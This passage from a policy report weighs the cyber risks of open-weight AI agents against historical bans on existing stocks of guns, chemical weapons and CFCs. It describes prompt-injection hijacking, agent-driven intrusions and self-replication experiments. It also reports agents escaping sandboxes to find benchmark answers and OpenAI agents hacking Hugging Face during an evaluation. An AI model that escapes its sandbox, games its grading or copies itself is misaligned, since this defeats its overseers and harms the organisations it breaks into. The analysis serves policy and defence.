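Moonshot changed the model instead. It removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without the cuts, which makes it possible to see what they achieved. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

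| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The version without them had gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor, K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of these, or about a sixth. The released model still solves well over twice as many of the tasks as K3.

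The likely reason is that exploiting software is mostly programming. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it might fail, test the guess and try again, much as K3.1 Pro did when teaching a simulated body to walk. Moonshot could remove examples of attacks, but removing the skill of debugging would have ruined the product. GLM-5.3 also supports this explanation, since its ability to build exploits grew faster than Z.ai had planned.

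Moonshot's cuts will last longer than Z.ai's delay because they apply to every copy of K3.1 Pro unless someone retrains it. But they probably make little difference to a determined attacker, since DeepSeek had already published V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on the same test and needs far less memory.

### Agent hijacking

Refusals protect other people from the user, but the user can also be the victim of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, an accountant might ask an agent to summarise the week's invoices, one of which contains an instruction to send the client list to an outside address. The model receives both the accountant's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and if badly trained, it may act on both.

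An assistant that needed approval would show the accountant the outgoing message before sending it, whereas an agent sends it without asking. Hijacking is therefore one danger that a tool-only rule would directly reduce, as long as people read what they approve.

CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack the models in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model it chose the best of 31 public attacks. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. Earlier DeepSeek models had done worse. CAISI found that they were easier to trick than leading American models, and that attackers could get them to send phishing emails, run malware and hand over login details.

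Closed models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, and some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less likely.

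Protection against hijacking benefits users, so they have no reason to remove it. Publishing the weights therefore weakens this protection much less than it weakens refusals. An attacker can still practise on a private copy for as long as they like without anyone noticing, and users who keep an old model won't get later improvements.

### The attack on Taiwan

The best-known attack by agents took place over four days in early July 2026. The Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of 1,395 files that the attackers had left behind. According to Dream's account in Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026), as many as eight agents worked at once. They mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

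Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that the attack came from overseas. It described a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents with conventional hacking, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The ministry also said that the affected bodies had "handled" the incident (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* uses "near-autonomous" rather than "autonomous" because people still chose the targets and assembled the software. It also notes that Dream is the only company to have published a technical analysis of the archive.

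The open-source AI that news reports said the attackers used was Hermes and OpenClaw, which are harnesses, not models. Dream's researchers could not determine which model ran inside them. It might have been Claude, which is closed, as easily as the open-weight GLM-5.2, so the reports do not show that the attackers used an open-weight model.

Tenable found that the agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and badly configured logins, and that the main change was their speed. The danger thresholds for cybersecurity focus on much harder work, such as building exploits for well-defended targets. A model could probably fall below all of them and still carry out an attack like this one if it could keep working for four days.

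### Open models, closed models and unknown ones

The clearest case of an attacker using an open-weight model is much smaller. In July 2026 the security team Unit 42 found a workspace that a Chinese-speaking hacker had accidentally left open to the internet. According to Tenable, the hacker worked alone and used Hermes with a DeepSeek model to scan for vulnerable systems automatically, but stole data from three targets and ran commands on 11 others by hand. It is unclear from Tenable's account whether the hacker ran the weights themselves or paid DeepSeek for access. If they paid for access, DeepSeek could have closed the account.

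Where the model is known, the more serious recorded incidents involved closed models, and in several of these nobody was using the model to attack anyone. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its agents. The open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

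| Incident | Model | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker found by Unit 42 | DeepSeek (open-weight) | Scanned for weak systems; a person carried out the thefts |
| Kimi K3 in a test | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Left the sandbox to find test answers |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI models (closed) | Hacked a company during an evaluation |
| Software repository | OpenAI models (closed) | Tried to upload malicious software |
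| Taiwan's government | Unknown | Broke into accounts and took personnel records |
| JADEPUFFER, an extortion campaign | Unknown | Broke into an AI platform and held databases to ransom |

There were many more breaches in the autumn, but little information about the models behind them. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a dozen or so incidents from the weeks before 30 November, including the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They attribute none of these incidents to an open-weight model.

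### What the lack of attributed attacks shows

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In September, Anthropic judged that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers. These warnings may be right, but both companies have a financial interest in them. They sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Nanos and colleagues expect AI developers to earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027.

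Nathan Lambert replied on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and little seemed to have changed. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, as he expected a leak to cause more incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He pointed out that most documented attacks involved closed models.

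An attack can take more than a month to come to light. The Taiwan attack ended in early July and became public on 12 August, almost six weeks later. Lambert was writing roughly six weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so an identical attack in the first few days after the release would only just have made the news, and investigators might still not have known which model the attackers used.

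A rough calculation shows how likely it is that serious attacks happened without any being publicly attributed. If each attack has a chance q of public attribution within the period, the chance that none of n attacks is attributed is (1 − q)^n. With q at 20 percent, there is a 51 percent chance that three attacks would all go unattributed, but only a 1 percent chance that 20 would. With q at 5 percent, the chance for 20 attacks is 36 percent. The lower value of q seems closer to the truth, because Dream and Unit 42 both depended on the attackers' carelessness, and Dream still couldn't name the model.

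The same problem affects Lambert's comparison with closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their logs for attackers and publish what they find, but no developer can do that for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a rented server. Closed models would therefore dominate the public record of misuse even if attackers used open models just as often.

Lambert's argument is stronger against the most alarming predictions. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. People would notice such a disaster even if nobody identified the model used. By early October, a model with similar exploit-building ability had been publicly downloadable for six weeks, and no such disaster had occurred.

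Lambert wrote that second post on 30 October, after a rush of disclosures of flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. He still saw a large difference between technology companies working hard to repair their software and public infrastructure failing.

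The evidence so far favours Lambert on the question of disaster and the two companies on the more modest claim. Anthropic said attackers now have more capability, and its own tests and those by CAISI and Japan all support that. It is unknown how much harm attackers have done with that capability.

### Defenders use them too

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its partners, including several Chinese security companies, used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 were medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans other people's code (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). Even Anthropic's test helped defenders, because its researchers used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a popular browser and reported them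 to the browser's maker.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help contain OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems, according to *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026). A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep the evidence of a breach private, and no provider can cut off its access while it responds to the breach.

Joshua Saxe called GLM-5.2 a security emergency in June, but weeks later he argued for more open releases in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, he says, so defenders have more to gain from better tools. His argument depends on defenders acting quickly. Finding 2,436 flaws helps only once someone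 repairs them and users install the repairs, and GLM-5.3 can turn a published repair into an exploit before users install it.

A tool-only rule would restrict defenders more than attackers, because Hugging Face would presumably obey it and the people who attacked Taiwan would not. A security team could still ask a model about a suspicious file, but the model could not search thousands of projects or respond to a break-in without a person approving each step.

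## Would the stock stay dangerous if all further training stopped?

A serious law against autonomous agents would probably restrict training too, because otherwise developers could keep publishing better agents for other people to misuse. Suppose that restriction worked perfectly and nobody trained or fine-tuned a model again, but every file already released stayed where it is. The stock of models in circulation would still include Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already modified to remove refusals. Neglect alone would probably not eliminate the popular ones for a long time.

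If all further training stopped, the danger from existing models could still grow as people learned to get more out of the same weights, or shrink as software was updated and its defenders adapted.

### What can improve without training

The owner of a frozen model can still write a better harness, connect better tools, let the model use more tokens on each task, run more copies at once, and buy cheaper or faster hardware. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques added after the main training run and works out how much extra training computation would have given the same benefit. Most matched the benefit of increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. But some of the techniques involve fine-tuning, so a freeze on all training would rule them out.

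Z.ai has published a more recent comparison that varies only the time allowed. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-development tasks, with limits of two hours and six hours:

| Model | Solved in 2 hours | Solved in 6 hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 | 94% |
| Mythos 5 (closed) | 181 | 247 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 24% |

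With three times as long to work, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 found between a quarter and a third more solutions. K3 gained far more, probably because it is slow. Z.ai set the limits using each model's usual speed, which was 40 tokens a second for K3 and 115 for GLM-5.3, so K3 needed nearly six hours to produce as many tokens as GLM-5.3 could in two. Anyone who ran K3 on hardware three times as fast could therefore expect something like its six-hour score in two hours. A ban on training would not stop people from getting this large improvement by buying faster chips. Extra tokens don't always help, however. GLM-5.2 got stuck partway through AISI's simulated network with plenty of its budget left.

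The evidence on harnesses is similarly mixed. When Japan's AI Safety Institute corrected the three settings, GLM-5.3's exploit score rose nearly 14-fold, but GLM-5.2's rose by only a fifth. GLM-5.3's gain came mostly from fixing a mismatch between the model and its software, which an owner can do only once. But better engineering can do more than fix mistakes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the security company AISLE in which small open-weight models with well-designed harnesses matched frontier models on some offensive security tasks.

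The preparation around a model can also make an attack much cheaper to repeat. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, puts total spending on Firefox at more than $100,000, including the cost of building a realistic offline environment and extensive preliminary testing. Once everything worked, attacking each new release with the same weights cost about $1,000. If somebody published a setup like that, the next attacker would pay only the $1,000. A freeze might even speed this up, because engineers who now train models could improve only the setups around them.

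Cheaper computing would help less than past trends suggest. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, but part of that fall came from newer, smaller models that matched the old one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year, which also depended on someone training them. Under a freeze, K3.1 Pro would still need as much memory as it does now, so its owners would have to wait for memory to get cheaper, or compress the model further and accept worse results.

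### What the freeze leaves out

GLM-5.3 shows how much improvement the thought experiment assumes away. Z.ai announced it about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, kept the same base model and changed only the post-training. These are some of its own results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 3.0) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
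| Professional work (AutomationBench) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Using tools (Toolathlon Verified) | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 |

The gains are uneven, from sixfold on Terminal-Bench 3.0 to about a fifth on Agents' Last Exam. They also appear outside Z.ai's own testing. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on longer and more realistic jobs. Some resembled several days of a senior engineer's work and required access to computing clusters and internal documents.

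On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 solved ten more tasks when given four extra hours per task, while the same base model solved 76 more with Z.ai's new post-training and no extra time. A regulator able to stop all training would have prevented the largest improvement in these figures.

Stopping all further training would be hard, since other people already had copies of GLM-5.3's base when Z.ai began selling access to the model. The released agents would also be fairly capable assistants for anyone who kept training. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can improve another model by training it, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, close to the best score of 41.8 in Z.ai's comparison. A frozen stock is therefore the most favourable case for a regulator, and any real stock would probably be worse.

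### What goes out of date

A model's training teaches it nothing about software written later, but a harness can make up for much of this by letting the model read the new code or look up its documentation. GLM-5.3's weights date from August 2026, yet with the help of published fixes it compromised six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Two months is a short period for testing how models age, but the result suggests that a model can attack software newer than its weights if it is given the necessary information.

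The loss should be greater where a model relied on memory. GLM-5.3 usually found Irregular's planted flaws by recalling the original code. A frozen model can't recall code written after its training, so this method will gradually stop working as programmers replace old software.

Programmers also fix the flaws. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions needed a second flaw that was not yet public. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Firefox's developers fixed it in the 27 October release, which should make similar attacks harder. The team also spent about $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome and failed. Both browsers now issue updates every week. But GLM-5.3's fastest successful attempt took 12 hours, and its time limit was 48, so an attacker could still finish before many users had installed the fix.

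If all further training stopped, attackers would get no newer models, and defenders could download exactly the same weights. A browser maker could then run the attack on every version before releasing it. At about $1,000 a version and one version a week, that would cost roughly $52,000 a year. The browser maker would also need a harness at least as good as the attacker's.

Few organisations are as careful about security as a browser maker. Hardly any owners of exposed Ollama servers installed security fixes, and the agents that attacked Taiwan mostly got in through poor passwords and similar weaknesses. A model from 2026 could still help a criminal attack targets like these many years later.

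### How far behind would a frozen model be in two years?

Defenders will also have better models of their own if closed developers carry on. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the current gap by taking each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The model did not change in those 29 days, and every frozen model would likewise fall one day further behind each day.

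Three months is near the low end of the estimates. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months, and Mozilla puts it at about 4.4. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached these levels earlier with unreleased models.

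The evaluation organisation METR uses time horizons to measure how much less one model can do than another, which a lag in months does not show. A model's 50 percent horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks mostly involve software. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

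If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

2^(*t*/*d*)

times as long. A three-month lag at the current rate makes the closed model's horizon 1.8 times as long as the open one's. So if K3.1 Pro's lag carries over to METR's tasks, its horizon is about 15 hours, or two working days. Two years is 6.7 doublings, which multiplies the closed horizon by 102 and takes it to about 2,700 hours, well over a working year. K3.1 Pro would still be at 15 hours, and the ratio between the two would have grown from 1.8 to about 180.

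The projection is very sensitive to the rate:

| Doubling time of the best closed models | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 2,700 hours |
| 4 months (10% slower) | 67-fold | 1,800 hours |
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's fit for closed models) | 21-fold | 560 hours |
| Frontier halted | None | 27 hours |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. K3.1 Pro's 15-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 35 hours.

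Tenfold increases also aren't all equally hard. Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple, which makes the calculation more reasonable for today's models. But the calculation extends about a hundred times past the longest horizon METR has reported, so the 2,700 hours shouldn't be taken literally. Even the slowest rate in the table would leave a frozen model far behind.

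A 15-hour agent could do everything in 2028 that it can do now, but it would have fewer good targets if defenders had spent two years searching their own software for vulnerabilities with much stronger models. An organisation that never used those models, or never installed the patches, would get little protection from the stronger models.

The calculation changes if the ban also stops the training of frontier models, because the closed models would stay at 27 hours and the ratio would stay at 1.8. Defenders could still work through the flaws that today's models can find, and would eventually finish if nobody was changing the program, but they would not get better at finding the remaining flaws.

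A tool-only law could leave defenders even worse off, because it would forbid their agents too. A law-abiding security team would have a 27-hour model with a person approving each step, while a criminal could run a 15-hour model without approvals. The better model might not make up for the slower work. Much depends on whether the law also stops progress in tools. Karnofsky, and Bengio and his colleagues, would allow a system that only answers questions to become more intelligent. If such systems kept improving, a defender could ask one to find the flaws and have people apply the repairs, and the frozen agents would fall behind without anybody building a better agent.

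### Could agents keep themselves running?

A government could not rely on people losing interest in the old models if the agents could spread without an owner. To do so, an agent would have to get onto another machine, install its weights and harness there, and have the copy do the same before somebody shut it down.

Several experiments have tested parts of this question. Pan and colleagues, of Fudan University in Shanghai, reported in 2024 that agents built on Llama 3.1 70B made working copies of themselves in 50 percent of trials, and agents built on Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90 percent. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up in which the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70 percent of the time, but they note that the agent had direct access to the target machine. When an agent doesn't have to break in, copying itself mainly involves installing software, which Muse Glimmer now does whenever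 a user asks.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models in a simulated job balancing the load on a computer service. The smallest Llama and Qwen models never replicated. Llama 3.1 405B replicated in 80 percent of runs, and Qwen2.5-72B replicated in every run and exceeded three copies each time. Starting another copy is a normal way to handle a heavy load, so these results are better evidence of poor restraint than of an attempt to escape.

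AISI's RepliBench (2025) broke the problem into separate skills, including obtaining resources, deploying a model and persisting on a machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. But RepliBench never required a model to do all of this in sequence, and a model that is likely to succeed at each step can still be unlikely to complete them all.

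Air and colleagues did test the whole sequence, on open-weight models. They told each agent to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of itself there:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0% |

The 122-billion-parameter model refused in another 77 runs, so it succeeded in only 7 percent of all its attempts. The higher figure is more relevant here, because people can remove refusals from an open-weight model. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

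The improvement from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.6-35B came from Alibaba, so a freeze on training would prevent another like it. A better harness might still raise the success rates. Many of the later failures happened because the model ran out of context or a transfer timed out, and Air and colleagues had not optimised the harness for any of these models. They also ran the tests before GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro were released.

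But the servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and kept login details where the agent could find them. Each also had the graphics processors needed to run the model, and the researchers gave the agent each server's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and badly protected.

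Suppose a copy attacks *k* suitable machines before somebody shuts it down, and each attack produces a working copy with probability *p*. It leaves *kp* new copies on average, so the population can keep growing only if *kp* is greater than 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of one in three, each copy would need more than three suitable machines. At the 122-billion-parameter model's rate of 6 percent on the third machine in a chain, it would need about 17. There would be enough time, since a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. Finding enough suitable machines would be harder. Even among the exposed servers in the Ollama scans, most ran models far smaller than these, and many may have been unable to hold anything larger.

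An agent could rent a machine instead. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single graphics processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. The agent would have to earn or steal that money and keep its accounts open. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found that a range of open-weight and closed models faced significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including trouble retaining context. Today's models are stronger, but a demonstration that lasted under three hours is weak evidence that a model could survive for months.

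An agent would also need a reason to start copying itself. Air and colleagues instructed their agents to spread. They report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. A frozen model would not develop a new tendency to copy itself, but anybody could tell it to. The more likely threat is therefore that someone deliberately releases a self-copying agent, as people already do with computer worms. Such an agent might spread through badly protected servers for a while, but nobody has shown that it could keep going indefinitely.

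### Software flaws, biology and fraud

Defenders have the best chance of outpacing a frozen stock in software, because one repair can protect every user who installs it. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that it ended when GLM-5.3 arrived. After a freeze, no stronger open-weight model would follow, so defenders could keep whatever lead they had and use it to clear the backlog of repairs. Machines that nobody updates would remain exposed, but a government could at least see what needed doing.

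Biological knowledge would not go out of date in the same way, because the human body can't be updated every week like software, and facts about a dangerous organism stay true after a model's training ends. It is still uncertain whether GLM-5.2 or its successors could give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. If one of them can, it will probably be able to give the same help in ten years. Defenders would then need other measures, such as controls on materials or better vaccines, and having better software agents would not automatically provide either.

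Fraud falls somewhere in between. Banks can add checks to payments, and people may learn to distrust a familiar trick. But a fraudster can move on to someone who hasn't learned it, and the model can write a convincing message without sustaining a long operation. Cheaper hardware would matter more for fraud than for most attacks, since a fraudster could use it to contact more people with the same small model.

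## What happened to existing stocks when other goods were banned?

A ban on new autonomous agents would leave people with the ones they already have. Governments faced the same problem when they banned guns, nerve agents and refrigerant gases, because large stocks of each already existed. Some let owners keep what they had, while others paid for it or sent inspectors to watch its destruction, and the results varied widely.

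### The guns that Congress exempted

In September 1994 the United States banned certain semiautomatic guns for ten years. A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each squeeze of the trigger and loads the next by itself. The law named 18 models and covered other guns with two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. It also banned most ammunition magazines that held more than ten rounds.

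The federal assault weapons ban exempted, or "grandfathered", weapons and magazines made before it took effect. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) estimates that the exemption covered more than 1.5 million assault weapons and at least 25 million large magazines. Owners could keep or sell them. Legislators had considered registering later sales of the exempt guns but dropped the idea while drafting the bill.

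The stock of magazines may even have grown. The exemption depended on the date of manufacture, so importers could still bring in old magazines. They brought in 4.7 million between 1995 and 2000, which is about 780,000 a year, or 3 percent of the original 25 million. Unless Americans broke or threw away more than 3 percent of their large magazines each year, they owned more in 2000 than in 1995.

In the six cities Koper and colleagues studied, assault weapons' share of gun crime fell by 17 to 72 percent, mostly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. Before the ban, assault weapons were used in only about 2 percent of gun crimes, while large magazines were used in 14 to 26 percent. Use of large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s in the four cities with data, which Koper and colleagues attributed to the immense exempt stock and to imports. They could not clearly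 credit the ban with any of the recent fall in gun violence, and thought renewing it would have a small effect at best.

Manufacturers also redesigned their products. Intratec's TEC-9 was the assault weapon that criminals used most. The company removed the barrel's threading and shroud and sold the result as the AB-10, for "after ban", which still accepted the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines. The Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for gun control, estimated that the industry made more than a million assault weapons after the ban passed, with only slight cosmetic changes. Congress had considered banning "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies, but dropped that idea too.

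Later estimates of the magazine limit's effect are more favorable. Koper (2020) calculated that such limits could cut deaths in mass shootings by 11 to 15 percent and the number of people shot in them by a quarter, though he thought these were probably upper bounds. Everytown Research, another campaign group, cites an estimate that keeping the federal ban in force from 2005 to 2022 would have prevented 38 public mass shootings. These figures are compatible with the poor results of 2004, because grandfathering existing stock delays a ban's effect. Koper and colleagues thought the effects were still unfolding after nine years, but the law expired in September 2004, before anyone could measure them in full.

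### The guns that governments bought

In 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, Australia's governments banned most semiautomatic rifles and shotguns and made owners sell them to the state. Owners surrendered roughly 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of all guns in the country. Nobody knows what share of the banned guns this was, because several states had never registered rifles. Gun deaths fell afterwards, but they had been falling for years. Some researchers credit the buyback with a large drop in gun suicides, while others find no clear break in the trend.

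New Zealand did much the same after the attacks on two Christchurch mosques. Parliament passed its ban on 11 April 2019, less than a month later. Owners could hand in newly prohibited guns, magazines and parts for compensation or under an amnesty. Anyone who kept one after the scheme ended could face up to five years in prison, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020). By 13 February 2020 the police had collected or modified 61,332 items. They had paid out NZ$102 million by the previous December, or around NZ$1,700 an item.

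The police had estimated between 55,000 and 240,000 prohibited firearms. Compliance was therefore nearly complete if the low figure was right, and about 25% if the high one was. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* does not settle on either figure, because the estimates were too uncertain.

Critics of the scheme used that uncertainty against the government. In a statement carried by Scoop, the opposition politician Brett Hudson complained that Customs and the police recorded lawful gun imports in different ways, and that the police had never reconciled the two sets of records. Nicole McKee, of a gun owners' group, said there was no evidence that the scheme had improved safety (Scoop's *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*). According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the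 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*, the auditors had found that the police ran the scheme well, but thought they needed to do more work to understand how much safer it had made the country.

Even a complete count would not have shown how much the buyback reduced the danger. People who hand in their rifles are probably not the people most likely to misuse them, so a buyback can remove a large share of the stock while reducing the danger by much less.

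### Chemical weapons

The most thorough removal of any stock took place under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. The convention required members to destroy the chemical weapons they held and forbade them to make more (Chemistry World, *World's declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job*). Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023), which enforces the convention, confirmed that every declared stockpile had been destroyed.

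Destroying existing chemical weapons took a long time even with the owners' cooperation. The American programme alone lasted more than 30 years, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. But the work was well suited to inspection, because the owners were a handful of governments, the weapons were bulky and dangerous to store, and an owner who handed over a shell no longer had it. The weapons were also old, and VOA calls the American stock obsolete, so the United States gave up little by destroying it.

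The convention removed nearly all the world's known chemical weapons, but inspectors could verify only what governments declared. SpaceWar reported at the time that some states probably still kept secret reserves, and North Korea has never joined. Syria is the clearest example of this limit. It joined in 2013 under heavy pressure and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

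### Gas in old refrigerators

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, rich countries stopped producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, according to Inside Climate News' *Long Phased-Out Refrigeration and Insulation Chemicals Still Widely in Use*. The treaty controls production and consumption but does not forbid leaks from equipment that people already own, which *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls "a major gap".

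Scientists call the gas still inside old equipment a "bank". Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, calculate its size one year at a time:

B(t + 1) = (1 − r) × B(t) + (1 − d) × P(t)

Here B is the bank and P is the year's production. A fraction *d* of new production escapes at once, and a fraction *r* of the existing bank leaks out each year. When production ends, P is zero, and the share of the bank left after *t* years is (1 − r)^t. A single model file's survival follows the same formula if nobody recopies it.

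The leak rate depends on the equipment. Spray cans and similar products lose everything within about two years. The others last longer:

| Equipment | Lost each year | Time until half is gone | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration that is not permanently sealed | 10 to 20% | 3 to 7 years | 1 to 12% |
| Insulating foam | As little as 2% | Up to 34 years | Up to 67% |

A ban on production therefore emptied the refrigerators fairly quickly, but much of the gas in foam is still there.

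Scientists couldn't count every refrigerator, so they long estimated the bank, the gas still held in existing products, by subtracting total emissions from total production. If companies reported producing 100 tonnes and 90 tonnes have escaped, the estimated bank is 10 tonnes. If they actually produced 105 tonnes, the bank is 15, so a 5 percent error in production becomes a 50 percent error in the bank. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) found almost exactly this sensitivity for the gas CFC-11 and concluded that the world had probably made 13 percent more of it than earlier assessments assumed.

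Lickley and colleagues then estimated how much leaving the banks alone would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. In their model, the hole recovers in 2080 with the banks left alone. It would recover in 2074 if all the banks had been destroyed in 2020, and in 2067 if they had been destroyed in 2000. The dates themselves are uncertain. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives about 2066 for the Antarctic, from an official assessment published in 2022. The 13-year difference between leaving the banks alone and destroying them in 2000 is a better guide to the exemption's effect than the dates.

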